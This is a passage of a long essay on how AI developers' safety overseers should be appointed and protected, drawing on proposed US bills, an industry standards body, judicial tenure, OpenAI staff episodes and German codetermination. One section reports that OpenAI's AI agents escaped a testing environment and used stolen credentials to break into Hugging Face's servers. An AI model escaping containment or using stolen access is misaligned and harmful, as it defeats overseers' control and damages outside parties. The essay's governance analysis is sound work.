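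The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government block dangerous models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). The evaluators would presumably owe their jobs to the government, so the developer could not decline to renew them after an unwelcome report. The assessors already embedded in some developers, by contrast, work under agreements with the companies.

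Illinois has gone further than Congress by passing its proposal into law. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that large frontier developers must undergo annual independent audits from 2028, the first such requirement in any state. How far this counts as outside appointment depends on who picks the auditor. Financial auditors are legally independent, but the companies they audit normally hire them and can replace them. A developer with the same freedom could interview several safety auditors and choose the one with the most lenient record. The state could prevent this by assigning the auditor. A later section covers the evidence on how auditors behave when the client chooses them.

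Letting a supervised body pay its overseer raises the same difficulty. In October 2026 Politico obtained a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) says that under the draft, independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically evaluate developers and their models. They would have to report any imminent risk of the kinds listed in the bill within 72 hours of an assessment. Developers could pay the evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results.

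That condition stops a developer from paying more for a favourable report, but the developer can still hire a different evaluator next year unless another rule takes away that choice. Even with this safeguard, Madison would have seen the evaluator as a branch whose pay depended on the body it was checking.

Anthropic's draft bill also shows how a company can influence its oversight without choosing its overseers. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The harm would also have to come from one of a few listed causes. Even a fully independent evaluator could do little about a risk below the damage and casualty thresholds. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the bill would make it legally harder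 to stop a dangerous release than it is now. Anthropic called the proposals sensible.

### The standards body planned by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic

The largest current plan for overseeing frontier AI developers comes from the head of one, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. In July 2026 he proposed a body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices US brokerage firms and is funded by them. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), developers would at first volunteer their models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had been shown to work, frontier models would have to pass them to be sold in the United States.

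Hassabis answered the worry about selection by proposing that a majority of the body's board be independent, that the members include winners of the Turing Award (the top prize in computer science), and that the body answer to the US government. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wanted stricter oversight. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compares his plan to the Federal Aviation Administration because it would create a federal agency that could block releases from its first day.

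The White House considered a version of the Hassabis plan under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees FINRA. The SEC is the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory organisations and supervise them (Fortune, 2026). But the draft executive order did not win enough support inside the administration, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026).

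The three companies then decided to go ahead without government oversight, as The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported in September. They hoped to launch the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. It would set standards for testing models before release and reporting safety incidents, and certify outside auditors. Nobody had yet said what it could do to a company that broke its rules.

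| Body | Who pays | Who leads it | Government oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| FINRA | The brokerage industry | A board on which public members outnumber industry members | The SEC |
| Hassabis's proposal | Mostly the AI industry | A board with an independent majority | The US government |
| SAFA, as planned in September 2026 | The AI developers | People the working group was still considering | None |

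SAFA as planned repeats the problem more directly than a staff-chosen safety board would. The companies it oversees would set it up and pay for it, and a working group within their own project was choosing its leaders. With a staff-chosen board, the voters would at least be different people from the executives who set release dates. SAFA could also spread the problem to other overseers, because a body that certifies auditors can screen them.

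Austin (2026) argues in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* that FINRA's self-regulation works only because the SEC stands behind it, and that SAFA has no equivalent of the SEC. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026) doubt that a public majority on the board is enough even with government oversight, because they worry about "composition drift", in which the public members' own conflicts of interest change over time and pull the board away from public priorities. They also compare a developer-funded evaluator to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which took their fees from the companies whose debt they rated.

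The companies' rivalry could protect SAFA to some extent, since Google has no commercial reason to want lenient tests for OpenAI's next model. Similarly, a Land accused before the Bundesrat cannot acquit itself. But all three companies would gain from rules that are cheap to follow, and perhaps from rules that their smaller competitors find expensive. Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026).

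The companies may also choose well. The candidates for scientific adviser included Beth Barnes, founder of METR, a nonprofit that tests the developers' models, according to a Chinese summary of The Information's story (李, 2026, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*). The working group had not yet approached everyone on its list. A company that wants credibility has a reason to appoint people known for their independence, but that reason is weaker for reappointing them after a costly decision.

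### Outsiders' knowledge and the capture of governments

Supporters of a staff vote can reply that outsiders know too little. Nguyen and colleagues largely agree, because they think few people can test frontier models properly and more and more of those people work for private companies. Outside evaluators also see models only at each company's discretion, under non-disclosure agreements and one release at a time.

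The proposed solution is to separate the tasks. Companies would lend technical talent and pay for shared testing tools, but they would not fund decisions about what counts as safe. Institutions with a record of public service would carry out the evaluations. Multi-year agreements would tie the companies' funding to access, including access to unreleased models, so that companies could not quietly withdraw either. Evaluation would be a career in itself rather than a stepping stone to a job at a developer.

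This would narrow the gap in knowledge, but training enough people would take years, and models are changing quickly in the meantime. In any case, the engineers could testify and lend experts to a board that somebody else appoints, much as witnesses inform a court without selecting the judge.

Madison's exception for judges offers the best support for letting staff choose the board, because it allows the need for special qualifications to override the rule on appointments, and a safety board needs such qualifications. But Madison tied the exception to permanent tenure, and an engineer who serves a two-year term on the board and hopes for promotion afterwards has far less security than a judge.

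The other reply is that governments can be captured too, so that an overseer meant to serve the public ends up serving someone else. In November 2026 PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the Commerce Department's AI safety centre, which is supposed to be an independent division of the department, had recently been asked to report informally to an office of the White House. Such a request gives people with a political interest in test results a chance to hear them early and comment on them, even if it changes no result.

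The Trump administration has also favored speed, at least some of the time. Austin notes that the president threatened AI companies with criminal and regulatory action if they tried to slow development. The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission joined the president's AI task force while his agency was investigating several of the companies the task force deals with. Overseers appointed by such a government might share the developers' eagerness to release, in which case appointing them from outside would produce the same outlook as appointing them from inside.

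In June the same administration also froze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight with an export-control order. Axios describes two and a half weeks of negotiations over their release, with no established rules. The government was independent of the company in that dispute, but it had no settled procedure that would have let anyone predict or check its decision.

These are good reasons not to let the president or a single department appoint a whole board. They are weaker reasons to hand the choice back to the developer, which is certain to have an interest in its own release, whereas the government may or may not be captured. The German and French chambers suggest a way to reduce the risk of capture. Both have many separate selectors, so no national leader can fill either chamber by winning over one office. A safety board could similarly have several outside selectors, such as Congress,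 professional bodies and the allied governments for which Nguyen and colleagues would reserve seats. The technical staff could then elect one or two members, enough to bring in the staff's knowledge but too few to decide a vote by themselves.

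## The case that security of tenure and powers matter more than who appoints

Madison exempted judges from his rule partly because, he wrote in *The Federalist 51*, permanent tenure "must soon destroy all sense of dependence" on whoever appointed them. If he was right, it may not matter much who chooses a safety board, as long as its members can't lose their seats or salaries because of their decisions and have enough power for those decisions to take effect.

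The US Supreme Court is a good test of Madison's prediction. The president nominates each justice and the Senate confirms them. Justices serve for life unless they step down or Congress removes them through impeachment, and nobody can cut their pay.

### The Nixon tapes

In 1974 seven people who had worked in President Richard Nixon's White House or on his re-election campaign faced trial over the Watergate affair, which began with a break-in at the Democratic Party's headquarters. The special prosecutor, Leon Jaworski, demanded recordings of Nixon's conversations with his aides, and Nixon claimed an absolute privilege to keep them confidential. On 24 July the Supreme Court ruled in *U.S. v. Nixon* that he had to hand them over. One of the tapes destroyed his remaining support among Republicans in Congress, and he resigned on 9 August.

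All eight justices who took part in *United States v. Nixon* voted against President Nixon, including three he had appointed, Harry Blackmun, Lewis Powell and Chief Justice Warren Burger, who wrote the opinion (EBSCO, *United States v. Nixon*). A fourth Nixon appointee, William Rehnquist, recused himself because he was close to three of the defendants (Vladeck, 2023, *21. United States v. Nixon*).

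This is about as clear a result as Madison could have hoped for, but it is one case, about a president who was already in deep trouble. Although the justices ruled against him, they also strengthened the presidency. According to Vladeck, they badly wanted a unanimous opinion and accepted many compromises in the text to get one. The opinion held for the first time that executive privilege comes from the Constitution, which means Congress cannot narrow it by statute.

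Jaworski's position was more like a safety board's than the justices' was, because he worked for the branch he was investigating. Nixon had the previous special prosecutor, Archibald Cox, fired in October 1973 after Cox subpoenaed material from him. Cox's two superiors at the Justice Department resigned over it (FindLaw's *U.S. v. Nixon Case Summary*). Jaworski took the job under a regulation that allowed his removal only for "extraordinary improprieties", and only after the president had obtained the agreement of eight congressional leaders.

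Nixon's lawyers argued that courts could not decide a dispute between a president and his subordinate. The Supreme Court replied that the attorney general could revoke the regulation protecting the special prosecutor's independence, but that it bound the executive branch until he did. The encyclopedia entry *Nixon, United States v. 418 U.S. 683 (1974)* calls this reasoning dubious. The same reasoning would leave a safety board vulnerable, because a company's directors could promise the board's members secure seats and then amend the promise a week before a launch.

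Cox had also been promised tenure, but his promise gave Congress no say in his removal. A federal judge later ruled his dismissal illegal, but by then Jaworski had replaced him. Jaworski seems to have been protected because people outside the executive had a say in his removal, and because firing a second prosecutor would have been politically dangerous for Nixon.

### Loyalty and promotion under life tenure

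One famous case cannot show whether justices usually act independently of the president who appointed them. *Supreme Court Justices' Loyalty to the President* (Epstein and Posner, 2016) examines about 29,000 votes that justices cast between 1937 and 2014 in cases where the government had a stake. Other things being equal, justices sided with the government 66 percent of the time while their appointing president was in office and 61 percent of the time under other presidents. The gap was clearer among Democratic appointees. Among Republican appointees, it was too small to distinguish from chance after controlling for ideology and other factors.

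The pattern is inconsistent among three Nixon appointees. In the raw figures, Blackmun supported Nixon's government more often than later ones (73 percent versus 68 percent), Powell supported both at about the same rate, and Burger supported Nixon's slightly less often.

Five percentage points is a modest tilt, and Madison could fairly call it a good result. But Epstein and Posner adjusted for ideology to isolate personal loyalty, so their estimate leaves out the main benefit a president gets from choosing a justice, which is a justice who already agrees with the president. Life tenure doesn't stop a president from screening candidates for their views, and it keeps those appointed in place for decades.

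Lower federal court judges also have life tenure, but unlike most justices they can still hope for promotion. Klerman (2026), in *Are Trump Judges Different?*, studied rulings on the second Trump administration's immigration policies between January and August 2025. Trump's lower-court appointees aged 55 or younger sided with the government in eight of ten votes, while those over 55 did so in three of nine. Presidents rarely promote older judges because they want appointees who will serve for a long time, and Klerman thinks the younger judges may be ruling with promotion in mind.

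Nineteen votes are very few, and the younger judges may hold different views. Klerman also cites a study of religion cases that found no such difference by age. *Courting the President* (Black and Owens, 2016) accounts better for differences in outlook because it compares the same judges at different times. When a Supreme Court seat was vacant, the appeals judges most likely to get it voted in line with the president's preferences more often than at other times.

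So permanent tenure seems to work well against the fear of losing a job and less well against the hope of getting a better one. An AI developer's management would have plenty of better jobs to offer.

### Upper chambers with and without recall

France once had senators nearly as secure as judges. A law of 1875 created a Senate of 300 members. The départements and colonies elected 225 of them, and the National Assembly chose the other 75 for life. A new lower house then replaced the Assembly, so the body that had chosen the life senators could neither reward nor punish them. Monarchists had expected to take most of the life seats, but they quarrelled, and one faction made a deal that gave most of the seats to republicans.

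Some of these senators later opposed their own allies. In 1880 the Senate rejected a republican government's attempt to stop unauthorised religious orders from teaching. Jules Simon, a republican life senator and former prime minister, was a leading opponent of the measure. He didn't have to worry about re-election, though he might have done the same with a nine-year term.

Until 1884, when a life senator died, the Senate chose the replacement. A reform that year gave vacated seats to the départements instead, but let the sitting life senators stay. There were 116 life senators in all, and the last, Émile Deshayes de Marcère, died in 1918, so reformers who opposed life seats had to wait 34 years for the last one to disappear.

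US senators before 1913 had less security. State legislatures elected them for six years and often instructed them how to vote, but could not recall them. In 1836 the Virginia legislature told both its senators to vote to strike the Senate's censure of President Andrew Jackson from the record. Benjamin Leigh refused to obey or to resign, and the legislature could do nothing to him except decline to re-elect him. He left a few months later. John Tyler thought the instruction was wrong but also thought instructions were binding, so he resigned. The legislature replaced him with William Rives, who voted as it wanted. A safety board member who resigned in protest would likewise give the selector a chance to appoint someone more compliant.

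German state governments, by contrast, can recall their Bundesrat members at any time, but this does not make the members dependent on the Bundestag, which cannot recall them. Insecure tenure is much more dangerous when the supervised body controls it than when someone else does. Letting engineers recall a safety board might be tolerable as long as the engineers were really separate from management, but letting the chief executive do so would defeat the purpose of having a board.

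### Napoleon's Senate

The strongest counterexample to the tenure argument is the *Sénat conservateur* ("guardian Senate"), which France's 1799 constitution set up to protect the constitution. Its members served for life, could not be removed, and could hold no other public office. They could annul unconstitutional acts, and they chose new members from candidates put forward by Napoleon, then First Consul, and the two legislative chambers.

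Few overseers have had more protection on paper, yet the senators gave Napoleon almost everything he asked for. In 1801 they approved the deportation of about 130 of his political opponents without trial. They made him consul for life in 1802 and emperor in 1804. They voted to depose him only on 2 April 1814, two days after enemy armies entered Paris.

Napoleon never needed to dismiss senators, because he could influence them in other ways. From 1802 senators could become ministers or take other posts. From 1803 he could grant a favoured senator an estate with a house and an income of 20,000 to 25,000 francs a year, which roughly doubled the senator's pay. He also gained the right to add members he chose himself, at first up to a limit and later without one, so any senators who resisted him would have been outnumbered.

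The Senate's powers were also limited, because it could annul an act only if the government or a chamber called the Tribunate referred the act to it. Napoleon abolished the Tribunate in 1807, and after that only the government could refer acts, including its own. A safety board that reviews only what management sends it would have a similar problem, even if its members had secure tenure. It would need the right to open reviews itself, and a fixed number of seats.

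### Caputo's plan for safety teams

*What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* (Caputo, 2024) applies the tenure argument to AI developers. Its model is the independent agency, a US government body that the president does not fully control. Governors of the Federal Reserve, the central bank, serve staggered 14-year terms, and the president may remove them only for cause. The bank funds itself with interest on the government securities it holds. A president who wants low interest rates before an election therefore has trouble getting them.

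Caputo's main example is OpenAI in 2024. Its Preparedness Team tested models for dangerous capabilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biology, and reported to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), which decided what to pass on to the company's leadership and directors. The chief executive appointed the SAG's members after consulting the directors. The directors could overrule the chief executive, but they relied on people the chief executive had picked for the information they received.

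He proposes four changes. The directors would have to ratify appointments to these groups, not just be consulted on them. Members would be protected from removal. The company would set aside money for the groups, independent of its continued growth, so that members could stand up to the chief executive without risking their salaries. The groups would report straight to the directors.

These changes would have dealt with the most obvious weaknesses. But the ratification rule depends on the directors, and Caputo recognizes that their position can be fragile. OpenAI's directors were leaving within days of dismissing Sam Altman in 2023. Separate funding would also leave one financial pressure in place, because a safety researcher who owns company shares can lose money from a delayed launch even if their salary is safe.

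Caputo admits that the hard-to-remove safety teams he proposes would slow decisions and use money that a company could otherwise spend on making AI useful. He also thinks that companies would still need outside regulation, and that even strong internal institutions might fail. In his view, the drawbacks are normal for regulation and worth accepting because a company's pursuit of profit can diverge from the public good.

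### The Supreme Court turns against the model

Caputo noted in 2024 that US courts were becoming hostile to independent agencies. The Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) has since removed much of the law he relied on. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer and competition law. The statute allowed removal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Trump alleged none of these and told them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. On 29 June 2026 the Court ruled six to three that the protection was unconstitutional and overruled the 1935 decision that had upheld it.

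The ruling directly covers only the FTC. But the Congressional Research Service expects, in *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), that the president can now remove members of dozens of similar agencies at will.

Caputo's favourite example has survived for now. On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court let Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook keep her job while she fights her dismissal. The Congressional Research Service reads that decision as upholding the governors' protection from dismissal because of the central bank's distinct history. *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026) describes a narrower ruling that the government was likely to lose because it had not given Cook a chance to answer the allegations against her.

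A private company can still protect its safety board from removal, since *Slaughter* concerns the president's powers under the Constitution. But opponents of such protection could use the Court's reasoning. The majority held that officials who use the president's power can stay accountable to the public only if the president can remove them. It quoted Madison, who had argued in 1789 that executive officers should depend on the president, "and the President on the community". Madison wanted permanent tenure for judges but easy removal for the president's subordinates, so a company would have to decide which of the two its safety board resembles.

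The comparison with judges seems to me better than the one with subordinates only if the board's job is to review decisions rather than run the company. Its supporters describe the job as reviewing decisions.

The argument also applies to companies. A president who fires an official has to answer to voters, but a chief executive who fires a safety board answers mainly to shareholders, who may be glad if the firing allows an earlier launch.

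During the debate over ratifying the US Constitution, an opponent writing as Brutus complained about federal judges that "There is no authority that can remove them", in an essay that the Federal Judicial Center reproduces. Brutus accepted secure tenure in principle but wanted someone above the judges who could correct their mistakes. A safety board could meet that objection with fixed terms instead of life tenure and an override that requires a large majority of the directors.

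The Congressional Research Service also points to protections that do not depend on tenure. Congress could forbid an agency to act without a quorum, or require more than a bare majority. A developer could similarly bar the release of any frontier model until a quorum of the safety board has voted on it. Management would then gain nothing by emptying the board before a launch, because the launch would have to wait for new members.

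### Tenure on a staff-chosen board

A single term of perhaps six years, with removal only for stated causes and by someone outside management, would remove most of the pressure over re-election and dismissal from members of a board elected by engineers. If only employees could serve on the safety board, their ordinary jobs would need protection too, because management could otherwise remove a member by firing them.

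Rewards are harder to control. The company could guarantee members their old jobs back, with the same pay rises as their colleagues, and bar them from senior management for a few years. A long ban would put off some ambitious and capable candidates, but a short one would let members try to earn promotion through their decisions, as Klerman suspects the younger judges of doing.

Secure tenure cannot undo screening at appointment, and long terms make that screening matter more, because a company that gets a lenient board will keep it for longer. Time is also unlikely to weaken a shared outlook as much as Madison hoped. The president who appoints a justice leaves office after ten years at most under today's rules, but a safety board member's former colleagues may still be working nearby on the next model. Seats for outsiders would address that problem better than longer terms would.

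## Are technical staff separate from the management they would check?

The case for a staff-chosen safety board depends on engineers sometimes electing people their managers don't want. But engineers rely on management for their jobs, and they usually own shares in the company. Most of the evidence on how people in this position behave comes from OpenAI. In 2023 its staff helped reverse the board's firing of their chief executive, and in 2026 many of them campaigned against their leaders' choices.

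### The staff letter of November 2023

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman and removed Greg Brockman, the company's president, as its chairman. Brockman resigned the same day. The directors' only public explanation was that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them. According to Allwork.Space (2023), more than 730 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board reinstated both men. They also wanted the directors to resign. Brockman recalled in *OpenAI's president talks about the 5 chaotic days after Sam Altman's firing* that the rush to sign the employees' letter briefly crashed Google Docs. About 95 percent of the staff signed, and Altman was back within five days.

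OpenAI's board existed partly to check Altman, and when it used its strongest power and fired him, nearly all of the company's employees took his side. In an election, management would have won by a large majority. But the directors never said publicly that they had acted over safety, so the staff were not judging whether a model was too dangerous to release. They also had several possible reasons to sign the letter supporting him.

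Many OpenAI employees stood to lose a lot of money. Thrive Capital, an investment firm, was about to lead a purchase of employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. The sale would probably have fallen through if the company had lost Altman and most of its staff.

They also had honest reasons to distrust the directors, who had removed a popular chief executive without warning. Fortune (2023) reported that Emmett Shear, the interim chief executive, promised to hire an independent investigator to find out why. An employee who cared about safety could still conclude that these directors lacked the judgement to protect it.

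Signing also carried little risk. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, guaranteed a job to anyone who wanted to leave, and according to Fortune (2023), the threat of a brain drain finally beat the board. A safety researcher might have reasoned that the work would continue at Microsoft whatever happened, and that it was better to go with it. Engineers who threatened to leave because they wanted a model delayed could not count on the same welcome from a company racing to release its own.

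Employees also faced pressure from colleagues. If Altman returned, the few missing names would be easy to spot. Each signature gave others more reason to sign, because the more people threatened to leave, the less the shares of anyone who stayed would be worth. An employee who privately agreed with the board might well have signed after hundreds of colleagues had. Even Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a director, who had at first sided with those removing Altman, changed sides and expressed deep regret.

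Nobody can tell from the letter how much each motive counted. A secret ballot would remove most of the social pressure but none of the financial interest. Staff might also be more loyal to a board they had elected than to one they had not. Still, Altman had largely picked this electorate himself. He told the podcaster Lex Fridman in March 2023 that he still approved every hire.

### What a delay costs an employee who owns shares

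A hypothetical engineer holds $2 million in company shares. If the safety board delays a release and the share price falls by 5 percent, the engineer loses $100,000, perhaps several months' pay, because of a vote by people the engineer helped to elect.

The sums are far larger for the most sought-after researchers. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that recent competition for talent pushed their pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars. Someone with $100 million in shares would lose $5 million from the same delay.

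Shares also give their owners a reason to fear accidents. Suppose the delay allows extra tests that make a serious accident less likely, and that an accident would halve the share price. An employee who thought only about the shares would want the delay if it cut the chance of an accident by more than 10 percentage points, since a tenth of 50 percent is 5 percent. This threshold is the same however many shares the employee owns, but it would be lower if an accident would reduce the share price further.

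| Fall in the share price after an accident | Cut in the chance of an accident needed to justify a delay that costs 5% |
|---|---|
| 20% | 25 percentage points |
| 50% | 10 percentage points |
| 100% | 5 percentage points |

This employee would release the model rather than accept the cost of a delay that made an accident four percentage points less likely, even if the accident would wipe out the company. Most people would find that reckless if the accident might also kill strangers. A shareholder cannot lose more than the shares are worth, however much damage the model does to everyone else.

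The 5 percent fall might be temporary, in which case it only hurts people who plan to sell soon. The conflict of interest is therefore strongest just before a share sale like the one in 2023, or before a company lists on the stock market. OpenAI was replacing senior executives ahead of an expected listing in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026).

Companies grant shares to employees so that they will want what the owners and executives want. A French mayor has no comparable stake in the government's success. Still, few people vote only with their shares in mind, and an engineer who already has $2 million may not care much about losing $100,000 of it.

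### The staff campaigns of 2026

In 2025 Brockman and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a political fund that backs candidates friendly to the AI industry. The fund said they would give another $25 million in 2026. OpenAI employees criticised the donation as an attempt by the company's leadership to block regulation. In June, Brockman told staff on Slack that he felt terrible about the distraction "for people here" and had no plans to give more, according to *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026). Ten days earlier, the company had said that no outside political group spoke for it.

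Lovely (2026) credits the staff in *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down*. In *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC*, Yildirim (2026) puts more weight on public anger about AI and data centres, which had made the fund a liability for candidates as well as donors.

The dates somewhat favour the view that staff changed Brockman's mind. About a hundred Democratic campaign workers urged their party to refuse the fund's money, but only in September, three months after his message. The best-known protest by OpenAI employees, some of whom pooled more than $200,000 for a rival fund, also came too late, in July. The promised money was already overdue by June, since the fund had expected it in the first quarter. The most likely cause is the complaints staff had made before then, supported by the public mood.

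This is a fairly easy test of whether staff would stand up to management over a launch, because Brockman saved $25 million by giving way and nobody's shares lost value.

OpenAI's staff also joined a much larger campaign, the "Pacing the Frontier" petition, which called for AI developers to slow down. Curi reports that more than 1,000 people at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google backed it. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni count 394 OpenAI employees among the signatories.

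By then OpenAI employed several thousand people, so the signatories were a minority of the workforce, though perhaps a larger share of its researchers. Even so, under proportional voting, just over a tenth of the voters can be sure of electing one member of a nine-person board.

It is less clear that the signatories were defying management. Yildirim notes that by September OpenAI's executives had joined Anthropic's in calling for stricter safeguards and more government intervention. Signing a petition when company leaders are saying similar things doesn't show that employees would sign if their leaders objected.

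The same problem affects the evidence from political donations. Pho and Waldron (2026), in *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's*, found that OpenAI's largest employee donors had put hundreds of thousands of dollars into supporting Alex Bores, a congressional candidate who wanted states to be free to regulate AI safety. Brockman opposed Bores, who lost the primary. Anthropic's staff, by contrast, gave in line with their executives. The OpenAI donors clearly formed their own views. Anthropic's staff may also have done so and simply agree with their employer, perhaps because people who disagreed went to work elsewhere. A safety board elected by such a workforce could be strict while management was strict, but its independence would remain untested until management changed its position.

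Anthropic's staff have shown some independence from management. Jacob Coxon, a researcher there, resigned in 2026 and publicly attacked the company's safety practices. Several colleagues who still worked at Anthropic endorsed his concerns, even though they had jobs to lose. Because only several did so, this gives limited support to the argument for a staff vote.

Employees at OpenAI also told Curi that they had helped move the company from resisting regulation towards supporting it, including a California auditing bill that it backed at the last minute. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company's policy positions depended on how fast its technology was advancing. Executives had also seen that some regulation was coming and wanted to shape it. But somebody close to the Trump administration complained that the researchers had "neutered" the company, which suggests that people outside OpenAI thought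 its staff did have influence.

### The dismissal of three safety researchers

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI asked METR, a nonprofit, to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. One of METR's main contacts at OpenAI was Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher.

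On 1 October OpenAI announced that it had parted ways with Korbak and two other safety researchers, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. A spokesperson said the company's investigation had confirmed that they "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). A week later the three published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, including the board committee that can delay releases.

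Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models *monitorable*, meaning that people can follow a model's reasoning well enough to catch dangerous plans. According to the letter, Balesni coordinated this work with directors and senior executives and took care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting. She asked the IT department to remove that access, but accidentally opened a sensitive message before it was removed. She says she told the executive within minutes.

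The three also deny leaking a story to The Information about new OpenAI models that would be harder to monitor. They point out that the article damaged their own work. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

An internal OpenAI memo praised the three researchers' contributions and said the company does not "terminate employees for raising concerns", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). A spokesperson alleged a "pattern of misconduct" that went beyond sharing information with an outside evaluator. OpenAI did not directly answer when journalists asked which policies the three had broken, or how it protects employees who raise safety concerns. It said it agreed with the letter's recommendations, which included keeping models monitorable and letting outside safety auditors work inside the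 company.

Both sides could be partly right. Korbak and colleagues write that OpenAI was developing its policies "in real time" during the Hugging Face investigation, so an employee could break a new rule by following earlier practice in good faith. All three fired employees had posted publicly in September in favour of slowing down or about safety concerns, which fits Balesni's suspicion. But hundreds of their colleagues signed the petition, and OpenAI is known to have fired only these three. No outside body has reported testing either account.

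### Voters and candidates who can lose their jobs

Management's power to dismiss people can affect an election even without retaliation, if employees cannot tell what could get them fired. Wang said the firings warned everyone still at OpenAI that they "could be next, without being told why". A manager who fired someone for good reasons but kept those reasons confidential could leave the same impression.

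A secret ballot protects employees fairly well from being punished for how they vote, but management can still remove them from the electorate by dismissing them. Most American employees work *at will*, which means an employer can dismiss them for almost any reason the law does not specifically forbid. In a fast-growing company, management can also change the electorate by hiring. If the technical staff doubles in a year, half the voters will be recent hires chosen by current management.

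Candidates are much less protected, because they have to campaign under their own names. An engineer who ran on a promise to delay risky models would be telling management what to expect. Once elected, a member would read confidential test results every week and probably talk to outside evaluators, as Korbak did. Members who handle that much sensitive material will eventually mishandle some of it, so a company that wanted to remove one could usually cite a real breach. But the company also needs to be able to act on serious breaches, so complete immunity for members would be hard to defend.

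Supporters can argue that top researchers have leverage because they are scarce. An investor in OpenAI told Curi that chief executives must embrace safety and regulation to keep them. But a company that knows this can still dismiss people whose absence won't slow the next model. Wang had co-led the programme that builds OpenAI's formal arguments for a model's safety, and that role evidently wasn't enough protection. If leverage comes mainly from making models more capable, the engineers who can most safely stand for election may be the ones with the least interest in delay.

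### Worker directors in Germany

German companies have had elected employee representatives for decades under codetermination. German law makes these representatives harder to intimidate than an American engineer would be. An employer can dismiss a works council member only for serious misconduct, and only with the consent of the council or a labour court. Candidates have similar protection during the campaign and for some months afterwards. Executives who can hire and fire on their own authority cannot vote in works council elections. In the largest companies, three of the ten workers' seats on the supervisory board go to trade union nominees, who need not work for the company.

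Strine, Kovvali and Williams (2022), in *Lifting Labor's Voice*, warn against giving workers board seats without the rest of the codetermination system. In Germany and similar countries, they write, unions and works councils support the worker directors, and company law requires every director to consider more than the shareholders. They describe codetermination as a system that "culminates, and does not begin, with board representation". A safety board elected by the unorganised staff of an American AI developer would lack the support of a union or works council.

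In 2021, Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining published the best-known study of what worker directors change. Until August 1994, even small German stock corporations generally had to give a third of their supervisory board seats to workers' representatives. A reform then exempted new ones with fewer than 500 employees, while most older companies had to keep their worker directors. Two otherwise similar companies could therefore have permanently different boards because one had registered a few months earlier. The economists compared companies founded shortly before the reform with those founded shortly after. As a check, they looked for the same before-and-after difference among limited liability companies, which the reform did not affect.

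Worker directors had no detectable effect on wages, the gap between high and low earners, or workers' share of income. If anything, companies with them invested more. This contradicted a standard objection to codetermination, that owners will stop investing if workers have the power to take the returns.

That result is mildly reassuring for an AI developer whose investors fear a staff vote, but it is very weak evidence about safety. The worker directors had a third of the votes on a general board and could be outvoted on everything, whereas a safety board would have its own veto. The result also covers only wages and investment, which concern people inside the company. A safety board's hardest cases would set the interests of everyone inside against those of the public, and wage data can't show which side the representatives would take.

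The lack of any wage effect could mean either that worker directors fought hard for higher pay and lost, or that they never fought for it. EPI's *Codetermination and power in the workplace*, a research survey from the Economic Policy Institute, an American think tank, finds some of both. Worker directors usually lack the votes to win, and they often defer to the shareholders' side because they recognise that workers do well when the company does. That may be sensible when the issue is pay, but on a safety board the same reasoning would favour launching a model.

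A closer test is how worker directors respond when their company harms outsiders, and Volkswagen is a discouraging example. Workers' representatives held half the seats on its supervisory board while the company fitted about 11 million diesel cars with software that cheated emissions tests. There is no public evidence that they knew, but they did not uncover the fraud even though some of the company's own engineers had built the software. American regulators exposed it in 2015.

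### The Volkswagen works council

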